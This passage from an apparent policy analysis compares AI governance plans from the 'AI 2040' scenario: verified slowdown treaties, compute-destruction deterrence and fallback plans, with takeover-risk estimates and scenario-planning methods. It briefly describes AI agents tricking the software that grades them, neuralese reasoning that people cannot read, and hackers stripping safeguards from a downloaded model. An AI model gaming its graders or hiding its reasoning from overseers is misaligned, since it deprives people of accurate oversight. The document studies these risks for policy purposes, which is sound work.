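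Defenders of the scenario replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, by regulating which ones companies may use. One of its authors was open to going further if the political will existed, but worried that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another participant doubted the premise, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, people with modest hardware are unlikely to find the breakthrough. But Plan A requires the people with the most computing power to publish what they find, so people with a small cluster may not have to discover anything themselves.

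Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem either. If officials from both governments sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn the efficient algorithm. Each could then run it on a few hidden chips, and neither could tell whether the other was. The commenter accepted that this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

It is also uncertain how much Plan A's own limits would slow algorithmic progress. According to one participant in the discussion, Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that publication alone wouldn't be enough and that slowing progress would depend mostly on regulators. The reader who wanted to destroy the factories doubted that regulators could manage it. In that reader's example, an Indian company improves its model with a technique it describes too vaguely for others to judge. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints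 to handle, and by the time it acts, several rivals have copied the technique. The reader thought such a system might slow progress by a factor of two at most.

That example is invented, but it shows why the efficient-algorithm objection is so hard to answer. Inspectors who count chips would not detect a new idea. If the breakthrough came during the deal, the rest of the world would have the same algorithm and vastly more chips to run it on. Plan A would then depend on those chips being enough to defend everyone against whatever a small cluster could do.

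## Fallback plans for when verification fails

Verification can fail before governments sign a deal or years afterwards, and the right response depends on how it fails. The monitoring equipment may be late, a government may refuse to admit inspectors, inspectors may catch a country cheating, or a country may decide to leave after years in which everyone complied. *AI 2040* covers all four cases. Countries that lack the equipment can stay paused. If the United States and China can't agree on inspections, the story branches into plans that the United States could carry out without China's consent. If a country cheats or the deal collapses, the two sides ensure that most of the new data centres don't survive.

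### If the equipment is late

Plan A's training pause should last about a year, but the countries could extend it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project writes that if countries still doubted in January 2030 that they could protect their models from theft, they could stay paused until they were sure. They could also stay paused until monitoring equipment was ready, which Harack and colleagues estimate would happen in 2032 or 2033. A pause that began in 2029 would then last three or four years.

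By then the world would in effect be following Plan S, an indefinite halt to progress at the frontier. In the story Hamamoto summarises, a new president calls for a global moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most of the existing chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Companies keep running the models they have, and customers can use about twice as much computing power because none is needed for training. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and every advanced chip factory. Covert projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

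Plan S still needs inspectors, but they only have to confirm that nobody is training a large model. If even the tools for that weren't ready, governments would have to switch data centres off. The AI Futures Project concedes that simplicity is an advantage, because well-meaning officials without much expertise would have fewer chances to make mistakes.

The group says Plan S might be better than Plan A. Its main doubt is how long a halt could last. It puts the chance that an international slowdown collapses or seriously decays within ten years at about 50%. If that risk stayed constant, an 11-year deal would have a 47% chance of surviving, and a 30-year halt a 12.5% chance. A halt might have to last that long, because the conditions Larsen lists for ending one include technology that can make people more intelligent and copy human minds onto computers.

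Researchers might also be unable to use the time well. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives the example of a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers would have spent it studying systems that soon became obsolete. If the world stopped in 2029 and the halt later broke down, the next race might likewise start with little relevant safety research. The paper still considers a crude pause much better than none. It estimates a 50% chance of a great future with ten years of harsh limits on computing power and no exception for safety research, compared with 20% without any slowdown.

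### If a government refuses inspectors

In the scenarios for Plans B and C, the American government is the one that refuses verification. Plan C begins with a president who promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. A coalition that includes the UK, France, India and Japan pushes for a deal, partly so that countries like them can have their own frontier AI projects. China insists on checking compliance itself, but the American government won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and the talks fail.

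The leading American company then reluctantly pauses, just as it is about to fully automate its research. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies tell the president that they could spend 20% of their computing power on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. They resume automating research, and from there the story follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

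Plan C therefore depends on how much of its lead a company would give up voluntarily. Kokotajlo once polled an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of them from leading AI companies, by show of hands. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that they typically expected the leading company to be three months ahead when it automated its research, and to give up a third of that lead for safety. That is one month, the shortest delay that counts as Plan C under the group's definition. The respondents may not have been candid in front of colleagues, but those who work at AI companies have some idea of how their employers behave.

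At the R&D multiplier of 25 that the baseline assumes for a superhuman AI researcher, a month could produce as much research as about two years at today's speed. But safety research may not speed up as much as other AI research, and a company would have to trust work done by the AI it was worried about. The AI Futures Project calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". It expects safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work for a few months to be enough.

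#### Replacing goodwill with law

In Plan C+, the government uses domestic regulation to slow American companies by at least two months, along with measures such as export controls to hold China back. Because all American companies must slow down, a careful one doesn't lose its place to a careless domestic rival. Any of the group's August 2026 proposals, from a temporary pause to a limit on risk, could serve as the regulation, and none requires foreign inspectors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly suggest moving companies' resources away from the riskiest research once AI passes an agreed threshold.

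Kokotajlo made a more specific proposal to the Senate in September. Hamamoto reports that he wanted the leading companies to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research and development from about half to about 10%. Larsen's best estimate is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, Kokotajlo's fivefold cut would stretch a one-year takeoff to about three and a half years.

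Chinese companies wouldn't be under the rule, though, and unless American restrictions slowed them too, they would catch up long before the three and a half years were over. This is probably one reason Lifland expects takeoff to last only about a year and a half under Plan C+. The US government could slow its companies further, but then it would lose the lead.

Larsen would like someone to write a full scenario for a more ambitious version, which he calls domestic-first Plan A. Under this plan, the United States would regulate strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, even if that required a long slowdown. Other countries might introduce similar rules without a treaty, and if they didn't, the United States could still seek one. A refusal to admit inspectors in 2029 would then delay the deal without giving the companies a reason to race.

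#### Sabotage

Under Plan B, the United States tries to widen its lead by damaging China's AI projects. The president merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the main American companies into one project, and offers the benefits of advanced AI to countries that join a US-led coalition. Countries that stay out become adversaries. Foreign governments ask how they could check that the US was following its own rules, but the US again refuses to admit inspectors. The rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to AI or to move closer to war.

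The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but still considers it significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S, largely because of the risk of war. A government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would leave the world with both a race and a military confrontation. Plan B also makes later cooperation harder, because few governments would open their data centres to a country that had recently attacked them. By contrast, an American president could still invite Chinese inspectors after Plan C+.

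### If inspectors find cheating

A country that secretly restarted an intelligence explosion might be so far ahead by the time other governments agreed on sanctions that catching it would be of little use. Plan A therefore puts data centres at risk of destruction, in an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Under this arrangement, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada. Neither country can defend its sites against the other. If the deal collapses, China can move to seize the American sites, and the Americans destroy their equipment as they leave so that China can't use it. The same happens in reverse at the Chinese sites in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working, which the rival can stop sending.

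*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* explains why the sites have to be so exposed. If they were farther from the rival's territory, the two countries might fight a war over them, or one side might capture and keep them. Or neither side might think an attack worthwhile, which would leave all the chips for the next race. In Mongolia and Canada, the owner has a strong reason to destroy the equipment first, so neither side may need to fire a missile.

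Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", which the other side agrees to leave alone. If the deal broke down, both would return to roughly the balance of power they had before it. The reserves could also include safer AI models, and chips that can run only those models, so that the two countries would lose less.

The arrangement resembles one that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest keeping this threat stable through measures such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a response would escalate. MAIM needs no treaty, since the great powers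 can already threaten one another's data centres, whereas under Plan A both countries agree to the threat and to building data centres where it is easiest to carry out.

#### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, raised the problem with the group while it was drafting the scenario. He doubts that governments would detect a violation in time. By the late 2030s there would be so many chips that an intelligence explosion might take only days. Even if inspectors noticed halfway through, the cheating country could copy its improved models and algorithms to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed, and start the next race with a large advantage.

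The attack could also take too long. A country planning to cheat might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepare to fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would complicate the plan. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy them all alone. The United States would then have to trust China to do its part, and China might prefer to side with Europe.

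Davidson worries most that a government would be able to destroy the data centres but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, whereas compute destruction requires a government to go ahead even though it will lose its own data centres too. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the data centres on both sides, which will certainly wreck China's economy, or keep its own data centres and try to catch up.

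The chips in cold storage make the first choice even less attractive to China. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. The reserves are divided as computing power was before the deal, with 80% belonging to the United States and 8% to China. If China carried out the threat, its computing power would drop from more than half of the American total to a tenth. The United States would regain that tenfold advantage if it responded to Chinese cheating in the same way. The threat is therefore more likely to deter China than the United States, which is a weakness in a deal that China has to accept.

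Plan A also confines factories and robots to zones where the rival can easily destroy them, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace its data centres if only those were destroyed. Carrying out the threat would then eliminate most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against these zones.

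As a possible fix, Davidson suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but in the scenario people don't begin to trust AI until 2039, years after the number of chips has become dangerous. Removing human approval would also make false alarms very dangerous. Kimpson's power monitor, which raised one false alarm in nine hours on a single chip, could not safely be connected to such a system. Human officials could check an alarm first, but they might then act too late.

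They would also need to know what counts as a violation, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds almost nothing in Plan A on how the two countries would decide this. Destroying an economy would hardly be a proportionate response to a company training a slightly oversized model. If governments have no smaller penalties, cheats could keep each violation just too small to be punished.

### If a working deal decays

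Governments have also abandoned agreements that inspectors could verify, including the New START treaty and the Iran nuclear deal, the two that Alexander cites in *Introducing Plan A*. Better monitoring equipment would not have saved either agreement. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments under the nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 after a change of president.

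*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* compares this danger with that of a covert project. It puts the chance that a hidden project overtakes the countries in the deal, or is about to, at around 20%, and uses the group's estimate of about 50% over ten years for collapse or serious decay. A successful covert project would be about 1.3 times as bad as a collapse, but a collapse is two and a half times as likely. On these estimates, collapse is the larger risk, although most of the debate about Plan A has been about hidden chips.

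#### The stockpile of chips

A collapse would be worse the more chips the world had built. Davidson compares the growing stock of data centres to dry tinder piled up inside a city by people who are trying to keep a fire outside the gates. More chips would make an intelligence explosion faster, and many more companies and countries would be able to start one, since Plan A spreads both chips and algorithms around the world. A government that suspected another of starting would be tempted to go first, so the stockpile could also help cause a collapse.

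How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, a failed Plan A could cause a catastrophe that the world would otherwise have avoided. People who are more optimistic about AI therefore have more reason to worry about the stockpile.

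Davidson also worries about who would win the race if Plan A collapsed. China is now well behind the United States in both chips and algorithms. Plan A publishes the algorithms and lets China narrow the gap in chips, so a collapse could leave China in a much stronger position, especially if nobody carried out the threat to destroy the data centres. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. But he believes Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

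#### Limiting chips instead of software

Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories instead, then letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, there would be fewer chips to start a fast intelligence explosion with, and countries would have much less to destroy. The day after *AI 2040* came out, Larsen listed a similar version of Plan A among the scenarios he would like someone to write. He added that limits on chips would be easier to enforce than the published plan's limits on algorithms.

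The main drawback of having fewer chips is that companies might have to use AI that is harder to understand. With plenty of chips, they can get good results from very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary words, but with fewer they would be tempted to use neuralese, a more efficient method in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Under Plan A, governments could ban neuralese and let companies compensate by using more chips. Davidson replies that researchers will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually, and could start with the help of weaker AI that still reasons in words.

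Better software also spreads more easily than chips. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress under Plan A's publication rule, assuming that software and computing power contribute equally. The share would be higher if nearly all progress came from software. Davidson hopes to reduce this share with tighter security and algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips.

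Davidson thinks governments should start with the limit on chips because it would be easier to reverse. If they later found that they couldn't make neuralese safe, they could build more data centres, whereas nobody would want to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of equipment if they found they couldn't police it. This is a good argument about chips, but software has the opposite problem, because governments can physically destroy a data centre but can't withdraw a dangerous algorithm once it has leaked. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to be either.

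### How the authors compare the plans

Lifland gave rough numerical estimates for the alternatives in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to the scenario. The table shows his estimates as Hamamoto reports them, except for the last column, which gives the range across five authors. Takeoff here means the period from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over the world.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
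|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: company gives up some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

All of these are guesses about situations nobody has experienced, and Lifland says the recommendation of Plan A doesn't depend on the exact values. The differences between B, C+ and C are too small to mean much. Plan B looks slightly better than C+ at preventing a takeover, but Lifland gives both the same chance of a great future, presumably because a war could also prevent one.

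Lifland doesn't think preventing an AI takeover would guarantee a good outcome, since the people in control of the AI could still misuse it. If people avoid a takeover, Lifland puts the chance of a great future at a little under 60% under Plan A and 40% in a race. This higher chance is a second advantage of Plan A, and it probably comes from more countries and companies sharing power over AI.

The authors disagree much more about the worse plans than about Plan A. They estimate the chance of avoiding a takeover at 70% to 81% under Plan A, but their estimates for a race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). Plan A would therefore improve the chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Under Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance at roughly 30% and Greenblatt at about 80%. Someone with Greenblatt's views would lose much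 less by settling for a fallback than someone with Kokotajlo's.

Their odds that Plan A will happen also depend on what counts as Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for 80,000 Hours, give a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". They add that even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### When a deal is worth attempting

A president in 2029 would have to decide whether to pursue a deal that might fail or settle for regulation at home. Lifland's figures assume that each plan is *attempted* from early 2029, and they are medians across good and bad implementations, so his 72% for a deal seems to include attempts that go wrong. If so, a formula that used 72% for a successful deal and 25% for a failure that leads to a race would count failure twice.

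Other estimates support this reading. Greenblatt (2025), whose essay introduced the lettered plans, put the risk of a takeover at 7% under a Plan A in which strong international cooperation secures ten years for safety work. The implied 93% chance of avoiding a takeover is higher than any of the authors now gives. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* gives a well-executed ten-year version a 95% chance of a great future, while Lifland gives an attempt 42%. The estimates come from different people, but the gap is about what one would expect if many attempts failed.

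The calculation needs separate values for success and failure, and nobody has published a full set. The following values are invented. Suppose a deal that holds gives an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, while settling for domestic regulation gives 50%. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

(value of settling − value of failure) ÷ (value of success − value of failure).

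The break-even point depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If failure leads to a company's voluntary slowdown, worth 40%, the break-even point is (50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 25%.

| What follows a failed attempt | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation, as strong as before | 50% | Any |
| A company's voluntary slowdown | 40% | More than 25% |
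| A race | 20% | More than 50% |
| A faster race with stockpiled chips | 10% | More than 57% |

Success here means that the countries sign a deal and it lasts. If half of all deals fail within about ten years, a president who needs a 25% chance of success must have at least a 50% chance of getting a signature. If failure would lead to a race, even a certain signature would only just be enough. These requirements are somewhat too strict, because a deal that collapsed after eight years would still leave eight years of safety research, which is worth something even if the race then goes faster.

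The 3% to 15% odds given for Plan A can't be used as the chance of success in this calculation, because they account for the possibility that no president ever tries it. That possibility is irrelevant to a president who is deciding whether to try.

#### Whether the attempt weakens the fallback

People outside government face a version of the same problem, because work towards a deal can make the alternatives better or worse. Scott Alexander argued this autumn against a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want safety-minded companies to stop building advanced AI, and their employees to quit, whatever anyone else does. Alexander supports an international pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, the outcome may depend on people inside the companies who understand the danger, and he thinks SURA would remove them.

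Zvi disagrees in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He accepts that extreme versions could damage the fallback, but expects reasonable ones to help on balance even if no deal follows. He argues that when employees quit and raise the alarm, other people take the danger more seriously, which could also strengthen regulation.

The two sides also disagree about how good the fallback could be. Alexander gives a "really good" Plan C+ a more than 90% chance of working, compared with Lifland's 45% for a typical attempt. Oliver Habryka, in an exchange that Zvi quotes, finds it wild to expect one country to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Alexander were right and the United States could count on such a plan, risking it for a deal would rarely make sense. If the chance of a good outcome were 90% with the plan, 95% after a successful deal and 40% after a failed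 one, the deal would need about a 91% chance of success to be worth pursuing. But Alexander doesn't expect the real world to manage a plan that good, so he still wants people to work on both the deal and the fallback.

The choice becomes much easier if the United States passes domestic rules before negotiating with China. If the talks failed, the rules would still be in force, as in the first row of the table, so negotiating would be worthwhile even with a small chance of success. Domestic rules would help less if the deal collapsed in 2036, after other countries had built their own data centres and learned the same algorithms. For that case, governments would need either a threat of destruction that they were willing to carry out or a limit on chips from the start.

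## Testing a plan against other timelines and futures

The AI Futures Project built Plan A around the automation of AI research in 2030, but thinks the real date could be years earlier or later. The day after the launch, it invited other writers to vary any of the scenario's assumptions. The date of automation is the natural one to start with. Planners can keep the stages in the same order, change the date when the automated coder arrives, and ask whether the people and equipment for each stage would be ready.

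### One plan on three timelines

#### If automation comes by 2028

Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is mid-2028, about a year and a half ahead of the baseline. If the later milestones follow at the baseline's intervals, superhuman AI researchers arrive around the end of 2028 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The president elected in 2028 would take office about five months before superintelligence, while companies were doing research at 25 times today's speed. During twelve weeks of talks with Beijing, the companies would make as much progress as they would in nearly six years at today's speed.

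The present US administration would have to sign the deal by mid-2027 for it to start a year before the automated coder, as it does in the scenario. Most of the monitoring equipment would not be ready by then, since even on Alexander's estimate a crash programme that began in January 2027 would not finish before 2028.

A deal would therefore probably begin in the middle of takeoff. The opening pause could still happen in a rough form. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* credits the scenario with working out how governments could quickly put together a crude stopgap deal and build a mature regime from it.

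Pausing new training runs would no longer be enough. Plan A lets companies keep running the models they already have, which is reasonable only while those models can't do AI research on their own. Inspectors with inference-only equipment could confirm that a data centre was running only an approved model, but the approved model would itself be the danger. Governments would also have to switch the models off or limit what they worked on, which is harder to check. The expert-level pause would begin almost at once, before anyone had tested the containment it depends on.

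A late deal would also make hidden projects more dangerous. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research and development, so the project has a two-hundredth of the computing power used for open research. By the group's rule of thumb, ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so the project would progress about 40 times more slowly. If it went into hiding with an automated coder, a year from superintelligence at full speed, it would need about 40 years to get there. If it had top-expert-dominating AI, perhaps three months from superintelligence at full speed, it would need ten. Published algorithms would shorten both times, and the rule may not hold over so wide a range, but a covert project would clearly have much less left to do after a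 late deal.

#### If automation comes in 2030

On the scenario's own timeline, the deal starts about a year before the automated coder arrives, which the AI Futures Project describes as only just in time. All the stages can happen in order if the monitoring equipment is ready. If the equipment is late, the first pause gets longer, which delays the later stages.

#### If automation comes in the 2040s

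Halstead gives a 20% chance that nobody will have built an automated coder by January 2035, so a plan should also work if the first one arrives in 2042, for example. Engineers would by then have had 15 years to build and test monitoring equipment, but monitoring could be harder because China may make all its own chips by the 2040s, leaving American analysts without foreign sales records to check. China would also have less reason to sign a deal if it had caught up.

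*Introducing Plan A* also gives a reason not to delay too long, which is that dangerous training may come to need less hardware. One reader of the scenario estimated that hardware and software each tend to improve 100- to 1,000-fold in a decade. Even at the low end of both ranges, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost $100,000 ten years later.

How much this matters depends on why automation came late. If companies needed until 2042 to build enough computing power, only the largest could afford it, and inspectors could still count chips. But if companies had enough chips for years and lacked a key idea, counting chips would achieve little once somebody published that idea.

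Political will could also be missing. One of the scenario's authors told a reader that a deal becomes more feasible as AI affects the world more, because governments become more willing to do unprecedented things. If progress is slow, politicians might see no emergency until the automated coder is almost finished.

| Part of the plan | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Early 2030 (baseline) | 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
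| Domestic rules | The part most likely to start in time | Useful before the deal | Feasible, but politicians may see little need |
| Training pause and chip count | Rough, and must also restrict existing models | As planned | Harder if China makes its own chips |
| Monitored restart | Waits for equipment | On time if the equipment takes two years | Equipment should be ready |
| Scaling to expert level | Partly over before the deal | About five years | Possibly shorter, since outsiders can catch up cheaply |
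| Pause at expert level | Starts early, with untested containment | 2035 to 2040 | Hardest to enforce if training is cheap |

#### Whether earlier is always safer

The author who expected political will to grow still wanted a deal as soon as possible. This author thought the danger from covert projects looked manageable if the deal started a year before the automated coder, smaller if it started well before that, and much greater if it started at the automated coder or later. The author therefore favoured pitching the plan to the present administration as well as future ones.

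This is convincing about covert projects, but deals also fail over time. If half of all deals fail within ten years, signing two years earlier lowers the chance that a deal will last until a given date by about 13%, which is a modest loss in exchange for a safer start. But if a deal is signed in 2029 and the automated coder would have come in 2042, the deal has to survive 13 years before it meets the danger it was meant for. It has only about a 41% chance of lasting that long, and about a 19% chance of lasting the full 24 years needed to complete the plan. Starting early therefore makes sense if automation is a few years away but not if it is decades away, unless countries find a way to make the deal last.

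### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The three timelines differ only in their dates. A plan that works on all three could still fail in a world where anyone can download a dangerous model, or where one company is far ahead of everyone else. Exploratory scenario sets cover differences like these.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published such a set for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The centre says the work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The team listed 25 factors that could change an important decision about AI, then dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others. For example, they dropped public backlash because it would matter mostly by making a treaty more likely or by slowing investment.

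Nine factors remained, and the team turned each into a yes-or-no question. AI research counts as automated if AI can speed up the entire research process at least threefold. A safety agreement counts if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. It published five scenarios, each with two endings.

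The team ruled out some futures by simple logic. If one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, the front-runner can hardly be an American company. Other rules reflected the team's views about policy. It dropped futures with neither automated research nor a reliable method of alignment, because alignment matters less when AI is weaker. It also dropped arms races without automated research. Together these two rules eliminate 192 of the 256 combinations in which AI never automates research, and none of the 256 in which it does.

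The published set is less imbalanced because it includes a slow future, but it has no scenario for a government that wants to prepare for a long, expensive arms race over mediocre AI. The team also dropped a very sudden takeoff as a separate factor, reasoning that it mainly makes misalignment more likely. The set is therefore better for testing a plan against different distributions of power than against different speeds.

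The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up progress and whether one actor dominates. In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. By early 2027 the leading company is betting on one last training run, five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people gradually find good uses for the AI they have. In the other, the run succeeds, and officials dismiss the breakthrough as an isolated case. Four months later a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers soon remove its safeguards.

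"Big AI" describes a world in which a few companies sell AI agents that transform work. The agents still need human oversight, but control over them concentrates in those companies.

The think tank concluded that no future looks like business as usual, since even wider use of existing AI would change work and culture. It also warned that automated research could outpace human oversight, that competition encourages superficial safeguards, and that power could concentrate among the companies that control models, chips and data centres. It advised strengthening cybersecurity, economies and public institutions so that countries can benefit from open models and still cope when people misuse them. This advice works well across the scenarios, but it leaves open how much to spend on each area.

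### Canada's national security scenarios

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a smaller exercise run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day on 26 March 2025. The organisers had sent them a background paper with a set of futures for 2030, and the participants considered what each would mean for national security and how a government could respond.

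The futures combine three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. CIGI and the participants matched each with a response.

| Future in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI below human level is everywhere | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
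| Two or more actors control superintelligence | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
| One actor controls superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Nobody controls superintelligence | Extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone building it |

Three of the five futures contain superintelligence by 2030 because the organisers chose futures that would reveal neglected dangers, rather than choosing them by likelihood. A policy that works in three of the five doesn't therefore have a 60% chance of working.

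The responses can also conflict. Encouraging adoption makes sense if AI stalls, but it would worsen the second future, where people depend on AI too much. Cass-Beggs and da Mota handle this by recommending reliable AI tools for general use, with limits in areas such as nuclear launch decisions. Officials could adopt both policies without knowing which future they were in.

A country like Canada has little power to shape the superintelligence futures alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments can prepare agreements for those powers to join later.

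### Checking one policy against many futures

To test a policy against a set of scenarios, planners keep the policy the same and ask, for each scenario, who would use it, whether it would solve the main problem, and what would be wasted if it were useless. A crash programme to build verification equipment, for example, would waste governments' money in the gentler ending of "Plateau", where nobody needs a slowdown. In the other ending, it wouldn't help much, because inspectors in large data centres can't stop hackers from running a downloaded model on their own machines. In "Big AI", it could help regulators learn what the dominant companies are doing. It is essential in a race between two governments, and in a rapid takeoff it works only if engineers finish in time.

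Better inspections wouldn't prevent the failure in the second ending, so planners should add defences against cyberattacks. They can then test the combined policy in the same way. A permanent halt to frontier training would prevent the hacking if governments imposed it early enough, but it would be expensive and hard to justify in a world where progress was about to stop anyway.

Planners also have to decide what counts as failure, because two ministries that agree about every scenario could still disagree about a policy. A finance ministry might reject one that costs 1% of GDP in a quiet future, while a defence ministry might accept that cost to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

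### Methods for deep uncertainty

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how events will unfold and how likely each outcome is. Timelines for automated AI research fit this description. In such cases, planners often look for a robust policy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

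#### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which begins with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then look for what the futures in which it fails have in common. They change the policy to fix those failures and test it again.

For Plan A, the model might vary the date of the automated coder, the share of chips that are hidden, and the hardware needed to train a dangerous AI. If most failures occurred when the deal began after the automated coder arrived and more than 1% of chips were hidden, planners would learn that starting earlier might do as much good as tougher inspections. The Centre for Future Generations discarded unlikely and unhelpful futures before testing any policy, whereas this method keeps them until the results show which ones matter.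 However, it can't reveal problems caused by factors missing from the model, such as a president's pride or a stolen algorithm, even if planners run it 10,000 times.

#### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, can test an existing plan without a computer model. Planners list what has to be true for the plan to work, then pick out the assumptions that are both essential and likely to fail. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are observable signs that the assumption is failing. They also plan shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

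Plan A assumes, for example, that training dangerous AI takes too many chips to hide. A signpost could be the size of the smallest cluster on which anyone has matched the best model of two years earlier. Restricting the most efficient algorithms would be a shaping action. Building defences against engineered pandemics would be a hedging action, since they would still help if small groups could train dangerous models. The method suits a short staged plan, but it can only protect against the failure of assumptions that the planners know they are making.

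#### Adaptive pathways

Dutch water researchers developed adaptive pathways for decisions such as when to raise a dike. Planners map out a sequence of policies and the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then set a trigger that leaves enough time to put the next policy in place before the current one fails. British planners use the same approach for London's flood defences, where measured sea-level rise helps determine when to build.

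An AI pathway might start with transparency rules, move to limits on companies' research, and end with an international deal. The longer a step takes, the earlier its trigger has to come. If the monitoring equipment takes two years to build and the automated coder is expected in early 2030, work has to begin by early 2028. If the equipment takes five years, work should have begun in early 2025. That date has passed, so planners who accept the longer estimate should start building now rather than wait for a signpost.

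### Regret

Planners can compare policies by their regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy could achieve there. If a policy scores 60 in a future where the best available policy scores 70, its regret in that future is 10.

The table below gives made-up scores from 0 to 100 for three hypothetical policies, with regret in brackets. Doing nothing new scores best if automation is far away, and halting frontier research scores best in the other two futures. The third policy, preparing now and slowing down only if AI research crosses a danger threshold, never scores best.

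| Policy | No automation before 2045 | Automation in the 2030s | Automation by 2028 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 90 (0) | 40 (30) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare, then slow if necessary | 80 (10) | 60 (10) | 45 (25) | 25 |
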